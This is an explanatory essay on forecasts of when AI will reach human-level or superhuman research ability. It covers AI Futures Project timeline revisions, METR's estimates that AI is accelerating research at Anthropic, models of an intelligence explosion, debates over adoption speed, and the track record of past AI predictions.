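The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, became known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, previously worked at OpenAI. A co-author explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year, but his median had already moved to 2028. Other team members' medians ran into the early 2030s. Many readers, however, took the title as a confident prediction.

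A forecaster's most likely year for AGI can differ from her median year because forecasts usually have a long tail of later dates. Suppose she gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the other 47% over later years or never. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2030 because the probabilities don't add up to more than 50% until then.

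The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objects that the Washington Post compared Kokotajlo's old most likely year with his new median. This made a delay of about two years look like three.

The project has also changed the milestone it emphasises, so its dates are comparable only when the milestone is the same:

* **Automated Coder** is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for code.
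* **Superhuman AI Researcher** is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
* **Top-Expert-Dominating AI** is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project uses this as its definition of AGI.

The table gives the medians of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
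|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Until April 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | in 2027 | in 2027 |

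The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model did. The delay came mainly from a change in the group's method, and less from new evidence about AI. The group became less optimistic in modeling how much AI speeds up AI research before coding is fully automated.

In 2026 the dates moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that AI agents had improved at programming faster than the group expected, and that its medians for AGI had also moved about a year and a half earlier. By August the dates for Automated Coder were earlier still, but the uncertainty was very large. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) give 10th to 90th percentile ranges of January 2027 to April 2030 for Kokotajlo and June 2027 to October 2070 for Lifland.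 These dates assume that developers go as fast as is technically possible.

The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up was due to AI. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

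All the forecasters in the group now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will match or surpass the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. At the start of the year, Kokotajlo's median for that was December 2030.

The new dates depend heavily on one estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by any value from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and acknowledge that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close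 to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Company leaders and individual forecasters

Leaders of AI companies have given some of the earliest dates. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were naming dates such as 2027 and 2028. Combined forecasts from the websites Metaculus and Manifold gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030.

Anthropic predicts "powerful AI" by early 2027, meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, notes that the company has not made clear how likely it thinks this is, although some of its statements suggest a probability above 50%. Redwood put the chance at around 6% and expected events to refute the prediction by mid-2027. It did expect AI to roughly double the speed of research engineering at the leading companies by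 early 2027. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI's effect had already exceeded this by November 2026, since doubling the pace of all AI progress is harder than doubling the speed of engineering.

In September 2026, OpenAI's Greg Brockman declared that AGI had already arrived. Company leaders have an interest in high expectations, but they also see new models first. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months, while other experts had underestimated progress.

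Ege Erdil, who worked with Ho on the energy limits of chips, is among the more cautious forecasters who study AI progress closely. In 2025 he expected AI to be able to automate remote work in about 2045. That is well after the dates given by Anthropic and OpenAI. It is close to 2047, the date AI researchers gave for AI that can do every task, although automating remote work is a lower standard.

### The forecasts side by side

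| Forecaster and date | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | HLMI: machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2061 |
| AI researchers, 2022 | HLMI | 50% by 2060 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | HLMI | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2022 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2164 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, for every occupation | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
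| Adamczewski, using the 2023 answers | Machines can do all tasks or occupations, with both questions combined | 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073, 80% by 2103 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same agreement among panellists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
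| Metaculus and Manifold, December 2025 | AGI, under several definitions | 50% by 2030 |
| Erdil, 2025 | AI can automate remote work | about 2045 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best humans without AI | probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI matches or surpasses the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
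| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best humans without AI | somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Anthropic | AI matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields | early 2027 |
| Brockman, September 2026 | AGI, by his own judgement | already here |

Some of these forecasts are compatible. The earliest dates are mostly for work done at a computer, while the latest are for every occupation, including physical ones such as plumbing and surgery. Someone could expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 and still expect robots to take decades to replace every plumber.

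But differing definitions do not explain the whole range of forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts and the AI Futures Project both forecast when AI would do nearly all non-physical work at an expert level. The median expert on the panel gave only a 20% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2039 that this had happened (0.8 × 0.25), while Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65% chance of reaching a milestone at least as demanding before 2028. The panel answered six months before METR published its estimate for Anthropic, and agreement may come later than the technology, but neither is likely to explain a difference this large.

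In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues write that AI progress could plausibly slow, continue steadily or accelerate dramatically by 2030, and they give no single date for human-level AI. A slowdown or steady progress would be hard to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's expectations for 2027. If progress accelerates dramatically, most of the dates from the surveys of AI researchers would be decades too late.

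## Why do informed people disagree about the pace?

Experts who define human-level AI similarly still predict dates decades apart. The deepest disagreement behind these gaps is about what will happen to the pace once AI systems do most of the research that improves AI. Experts also disagree about how well AI tests predict performance on real work and how long people take to adopt a new technology.

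### When AI does the research

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" once machines could design better machines than people can. Each improvement would make the machines better at finding the next one, a feedback called recursive improvement. But researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work.

The number r expresses the balance between the two. It is how many times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software quality here means how much developers get from each FLOP, and cumulative effort is all the research done so far.

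Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When software quality doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research proceeds twice as fast. But doubling the quality again requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), which takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the previous doubling did. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

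2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is exactly 1, each doubling takes the same amount of time. If r is 1.2, each takes about 11% less time than the last, and if r is 0.7, each takes about 35% longer.

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of three a year, software quality doubles about 1.6 times a year. In that case, r is 1.6 if cumulative effort doubles once a year and 0.8 if it doubles twice. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes this comparison with data from several fields, measuring effort by the number of human researchers. It concludes that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which puts r above 1.

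Estimates of r for single fields fall on both sides of 1. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for image recognition. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates the feedback loop with fixed computing power. In it, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle on a logarithmic scale. The table shows how much the pace depends on r if the first doubling takes six months.

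| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (a 1,000-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | 9,000 years |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 27 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3 years |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | 15 months |

With r at 1.2, the formula allows an infinite number of doublings in less than five years. This is called hyperbolic growth. Genewein and colleagues expect that in any real system, obstacles would slow the growth long before it became infinite, but nobody knows when.

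The historical data cannot settle whether r is above 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes the evidence that r is above 1 as suggestive but highly uncertain, because the data are weak and the models leave things out. For example, the number of chips available for experiments grew along with the number of researchers, so an estimate that counts only researchers credits them with progress that the extra chips made possible.

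### Chips and time as brakes

Testing ideas in AI research requires chips, so even a million automated researchers would achieve little if they had to wait for the same chips. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI describes computing power as a limit on its own research and expects that it may matter more as AI removes other obstacles.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so research output is proportional to the square root of each. With a fixed number of chips, doubling the labour raises output by only 41%, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last. An r of 1.2 now makes each doubling 26% longer instead of 11% shorter, and progress accelerates only if r is above 2. Two people can therefore agree on r but disagree about whether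 there will be an explosion.

Cotra's equal weights are an assumption, but answers from OpenAI's researchers imply similar ones. The company asked them what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). In a model like Cotra's, these two losses are equally bad if computing power has a weight of about 0.6 and labour about 0.4.

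There are two good replies to the objection about chips. Forethought points out that algorithmic improvements have historically made experiments more efficient, so the same chips can run more of them. Better AI researchers might also choose better experiments. If doubling software quality made the AI workforce both larger and more skilled, and therefore four times as productive, the square root would reduce this to a factor of two and the original formula would apply again.

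Neither reply helps with algorithms that show their value only in very large models. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks much algorithmic progress may depend on such ideas. If so, a fixed supply of chips would slow the search for better software, however clever the AI researchers were.

Training also takes time. A new model can help with research only after months of training and testing. Forethought replies that more efficient algorithms can shorten training runs, as they have in the past. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows what happens if they do not. He compares the feedback with the growing difficulty of research in a single ratio:

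R = χ × a / σ

Here a is how much a small gain in capability raises research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that survives checking and reaches the next model, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, a gain leads to a larger one in the next generation. With a = 3, χ = 0.5 and σ = 1, R is 1.5. If human reviewers could check only half as much of the AI's work, χ would fall to 0.25 and R to 0.75, and each gain would be smaller than the last.

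Even when R is above 1, the time between generations limits the speed. An initial gain grows at a rate of at most ln R ÷ τ, where τ is the delay before one improvement helps produce the next. With R at 1.5 and a delay of six months, the gain takes at least ten months to double, no matter how much research the company does in the meantime. Burtsev adds that R can fall below 1 as the good ideas run out, so an explosion might be short. Fast progress does not prove that R is above 1, because a company can also speed up by buying more chips.

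### Evidence from inside the companies

Until 2026 this debate was mostly theoretical. OpenAI has since begun publishing data on how well its agents do the work its researchers give them. Working without human help, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so part of the rise could come from researchers choosing tasks better.

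Success also varied by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. People still have to do the work agents cannot, which limits how much agents can speed up research. If coding is half of a researcher's job and nothing speeds up the other half, even instant coding can only double that researcher's output. A reader made this point in response to Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who had estimated the speed-up at Anthropic from the amount of code its staff produced.

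People also still choose the direction of research. In September, OpenAI wrote that planning made up a minimal share of its agents' output, and that more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. This may be changing. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that staff who examined ideas behind GPT-6 Astra credited them to people, but said that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The staff still complained about the agents' research judgement.

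None of these figures measures how fast AI itself improves. METR staff tried to measure this during 11 weeks at Anthropic, comparing the company's models on an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

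Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, argues that doubling the pace of progress requires a far larger increase in research labour. Training computation was not growing any faster, so the whole acceleration had to come from better algorithms. If computation and algorithms had each contributed half of past progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. In her model, labour must then rise by the square of that, or ninefold. She estimates a fourfold to ninefold increase, which she raises to about tenfold because ideas have become harder to find. Anthropic's staff put the figure at about 12 in informal reports.

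Programmers' own reports of how much time AI saves them can be badly wrong. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. METR's *February 2026 progress report* suggests that newer models do save time, but METR could no longer measure the saving reliably in this way because many programmers avoided tasks they might have to do without AI.

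Davidson thinks the Anthropic figures rule out the strongest version of the objection about chips. If progress could go no faster than the supply of computing power, extra AI labour would have made little difference. He thinks a shortage of chips could still seriously slow progress later, which also fits the figures. If the staff are right, a twelvefold increase in labour only doubled progress.

He now expects AI to take over AI research much sooner than he did before, but is only moderately more confident that an explosion will follow. Even without an explosion, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast. Lifland and colleagues expect a larger speed-up. The new evidence has therefore narrowed the dispute about whether AI speeds up AI research, but not about whether the speed-up will sustain itself. That depends on r and on how well labour can replace experiments,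 and nobody has measured either directly.

### How far METR's trend can be extended

METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2024, and Faisal puts the recent doubling time at 3.6 months. Going from tasks that take a working week (40 hours) to tasks that take a working year requires 5.6 doublings, which would take until August 2028 at the recent pace and until spring 2030 at the older one.

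Recent progress has been faster than some people expected. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025) suggested that agents might match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade if recent trends continued. If agents' time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach month-long tasks in mid-2027. But the horizon is measured on tasks that a program can score, and few research projects are like that.

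Measurement error makes it hard to tell which pace is right. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than 12 times the lower, or 3.6 doublings, which would take about two years at the older pace and 13 months at the recent one.

Extrapolating from a single jump is even riskier. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimated a time horizon of about 87 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. It converted the model's gain on a benchmark index into 2.86 doublings, starting from 12 hours (12 × 2^2.86). By the end of the year, newer models could still complete only tasks about a working week long, so the estimate was probably too high.

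Sceptics' stronger objection is that benchmark tasks are easier than real work. In METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), an agent given some real software tasks often wrote code that passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a person's review. Human reviewers also care whether code is well documented and easy to maintain, which the tests did not check.

How much the gap between benchmark-based and real-work horizons affects the dates depends on whether it is growing. In Naam's comparison, benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as real-work horizons at OpenAI. If that ratio stayed constant, real work would lag by about five doublings, or 18 months at the recent pace, and the lag would lengthen if the ratio grew.

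OpenAI's delegated tasks offer a rough check. If we assume typical task lengths of 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes, and fit METR's curve to the two success rates for each month, we get a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. That is one doubling every five months. This calculation uses only two points for each month, and an AI system judged which tasks succeeded, but it suggests that agents have been improving at real work almost as fast as on METR's tests, from a much lower level.

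This evidence makes it hard to dismiss the trend as a product of artificial tests, but people still disagree about how capable agents are now. Agents appear able to do a week's work when judged by benchmarks, but on OpenAI's own tasks they fail at more than half of the jobs that take a person an afternoon.

### Does adoption take decades?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, even if researchers keep improving it quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing new methods, developing useful products and adopting those products. They think adoption can go only as fast as people, organisations and laws change.

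Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners at first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, after owners had given each machine its own motor, rearranged their buildings around the flow of work and retrained their staff. A hospital or a bank that adopts AI may likewise have to reorganise its work before it benefits much.

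Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Developers of self-driving cars had to collect experience on the road, improve the system, and expand a little at a time. Many products need this kind of learning from real use, which developers cannot do in a laboratory beforehand. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against measuring adoption by the number of users, because someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user but has hardly changed how they work.

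People who expect faster adoption reply that AI needs less new equipment than electricity did, because customers already have computers and internet connections. Customers can also give instructions in ordinary language. Prices are falling too. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that, since 2023, the price of reaching a given score on reasoning, mathematics and science tests has fallen 13-fold a year on average.

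AI can also do some of the work needed to adopt it. Companies change slowly partly because rewriting their old software is expensive and risky. Genewein and colleagues mention a project in which AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in less than two weeks. Agents can remove some of these technical delays, but not legal barriers such as medical licensing laws.

Revenue growth supports the case for a fast pace. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he covers. Customers rarely increase their spending that fast on something they don't use. But revenue doesn't show how widely a technology has spread, because a few software companies running thousands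 of agents can spend more than millions of occasional users.

Adoption has been very fast inside AI companies. In January, the typical OpenAI researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at list prices, and by October, $2,400. These workplaces are unusual because the staff build the tools, understand their faults and don't need a regulator's approval to use them.

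An AI company can use its own models to develop better ones while most other organisations are still deciding whether to buy them. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right that hospitals, courts and factories will adopt AI slowly, without that doing much to slow AI research. The evidence from 2026 has narrowed the dispute about software and AI research, where adoption is plainly fast, but it has settled little about regulated and physical work.

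### Trends and base rates

Forecasters also disagree about which past evidence to use. Some extend recent trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. Others start from a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened over a much longer period.

A simple base rate treats every year since 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, as a failed attempt to build AGI. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of success in the next m years after n failures is

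m / (n + m + 1)

With 70 failures, this gives 10/81, or 12%, for the next ten years. But the rule gives the first year a 50% chance of success, which is far too high for AGI. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson preferred a chance of about 1 in 300 for the first year. The 1 in the formula then becomes 299, and the chance for the next ten years falls to 10/379, or 2.6%.

One objection to treating each year as an equal attempt at AGI is that developers now use vastly more computation and employ far more researchers than in 1956. Davidson also counted attempts by research effort and computation, which gives recent years much more weight. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, which he meant as a starting point before considering how capable AI already was.

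Recent evidence can change such a starting point a lot. Suppose the events of 2026 were 50 times as likely if AGI is less than ten years away as if it isn't. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 50, which raises a probability of 2.6% to 57% and one of 12% to 88%. If the events were only three times as likely, the results are 7.5% and 30%. People who share a base rate can therefore reach very different estimates because they disagree about how surprising the recent evidence is.

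Much of the acceleration surprised even people who expected fast progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz adds that others might have seen no acceleration because the released models alone could be read as one jump on an otherwise unchanged trend. The acceleration became clear only with data on models that Anthropic had not released.

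Base rates are more persuasive about the economy than about AI's abilities. Income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year for about 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. This is a good reason to doubt that any one invention will soon make the whole economy grow ten times as fast. It is much weaker evidence about when a machine will be able to do AI research, because test scores and computing power have always grown much faster than that.

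### Who makes the forecasts

The people who know most about AI often have something to gain from what others believe about it. High expectations help a company attract investors and staff, but a company may also have reasons to play down its progress. Cotra explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold, which is met when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to research and AI is a plausible cause of the increase. Crossing it would draw attention to the risks. Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has.

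An earlier Anthropic report shows how much wording can matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that the speedup might plausibly have passed two already. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

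Outsiders cannot check most of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence it had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR took no payment from Anthropic but depended on the company for access. METR's staff were unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence, so publishing all of it might not settle the disagreement.

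Independent forecasters have commitments too. Lifland and colleagues want governments and companies to pause or slow the development of the most advanced AI, and early dates make their case more urgent. But they may just as well want a pause because their forecasts are early. Critics who have built a reputation on doubting AI would risk it by changing their minds.

Self-selection can distort a group's opinion even if every member is honest. Imagine 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 expect AGI soon. If half of those 100 decide to work on AGI forecasting, but only 5% of the other 900 do, the forecasting field has 50 members who expect AGI soon and 45 who don't. A view held by a tenth of researchers has become the majority view among forecasters. Surveys of all AI researchers reduce this problem, despite their low response rates.

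Comparing dated forecasts with what happened is a better test of forecasters than considering their interests or self-selection. We can't tell from either how large a forecaster's error is, or even whether the forecast is too fast or too slow.

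## Have forecasts of AI been too slow or too fast?

Some forecasts of AI have been too slow and others too fast. Some of the field's founders expected human-level machines before 1990. Since 2022, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests, and very few expected it to solve famous mathematical problems by 2026. But several well-known forecasts about cars and jobs were too fast.

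### The founders' forecasts

In 1957 Herbert Simon gave a lecture he had written with Allen Newell, another founder of AI. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) remarks on how much change these very well-informed men expected within about ten years. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* quotes four forecasts from the published text: within ten years, a computer would be world chess champion, a computer would prove an important new mathematical theorem, a computer would write music that critics admired, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about such programs. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, about 30 years after the deadline.

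People remember Simon mostly for another forecast, that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within 20 years. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon* dates it to his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, putting the deadline at 1985. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their sources for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960 and finds it less bold in context. Simon added that people would keep an economic advantage in some manual work and in services that depend on meeting customers face to face. But he still said machines would be technically capable of all work, and in 1985 they were nowhere near that.

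Part of the optimism came from chess. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, early researchers believed that a program that played great chess would reveal principles behind all intelligent behaviour. Deep Blue did play great chess, but it couldn't do anything else.

Not everyone was so optimistic, and one of the most extreme forecasts may not be genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42%, the largest group, in more than 50 years, which meant after 2022. By 1977 John McCarthy, a founder of the field, was saying it would take "five to 500 years".

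### Driverless cars and radiologists

More recent forecasts have also been too early, especially those about physical work and professional jobs. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but in 2020 it had none. Google's sister company Waymo opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public that year, but only around Phoenix, Arizona.

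Wide use of autonomous vehicles is taking longer still. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that they made 0.27% of US rideshare trips in the last quarter of 2024. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the share to reach 20% by the end of 2030, which would require it to double every year.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss, because the number of US radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023 and hospitals were still short of them. This is stronger evidence against Hinton's advice than against his prediction, because software could read scans better than radiologists without replacing them. Radiologists also carry out procedures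 and advise other doctors.

### Always 20 years away

I. J. Good, who predicted the intelligence explosion, kept changing his forecast. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years. In 1962 he named 1978, 16 years away, and in 1970 he named 1994, 24 years away.

In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested whether such dates are typical. They took 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950 and reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range. Of the 62 predictions they labelled "expert", 21 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the other 33 (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern.

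One explanation for the pattern is that a date 20 years away makes a forecaster's work seem important but is too distant to embarrass her during her career. Another popular theory is that forecasters predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for this theory, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

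Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala had compared experts with other people incorrectly because they misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert, so some people appeared in both groups. After Armstrong corrected the grouping, 27% of predictions by AI researchers placed human-level AI 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 54% for researchers working specifically on AGI, 47% for futurists, and 36% for everyone together.

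After the correction, forecasters therefore still favor dates about two decades ahead, but the claim that experts forecast no differently from others no longer holds. The pattern can't show that a particular forecast is wrong. People who always say "in 20 years" will eventually be right, and predictions of this kind made in 2010 give dates between 2026 and 2035.

### The 2022 tournament

The evidence on recent forecasts is better, because researchers asked precise questions and waited to see the outcomes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of the 172 questions that had known answers. The table shows the probabilities that forecasters gave to what AI later achieved.

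| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions on 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One surprise at a forecast probability of 9% is weak evidence that the forecasters were wrong. If the four results were independent, the probability of all four happening would be 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts'. Better language models contributed to all four, so the results were not independent and the evidence is weaker than those odds suggest. Even so, both groups clearly expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters underestimated it more.

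The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so those who underestimated AI were not pessimistic about technology in general. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 600,000, but the machines captured 10,000.

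Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

### Todd's scoring of 18 months

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. Some were his own, including several he had made as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

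| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
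| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd had been more optimistic than most about both test scores. According to Bengio and colleagues, the panel's experts expected a score of 55% on FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Todd says he erred partly because he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one.

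The most aggressive forecasts did rather well. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, the largest AI company has a yearly revenue rate of $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic's actual rate was about $65 billion. But Todd reports that events overall had moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario, so the scenario was somewhat too fast. He also concludes that what company leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

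Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and several of them depend on the same improvement in models, so they are not independent evidence. One of his own forecasts, a median of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' revenue by the end of 2026, may also have been too high. But it is hard to find a fair set of test scores from this period that would make the typical forecast look too fast.

### Mathematics in 2026

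Forecasters were furthest off on mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would solve a major open math problem, such as one of the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). The median estimate was about 2054, according to Todd.

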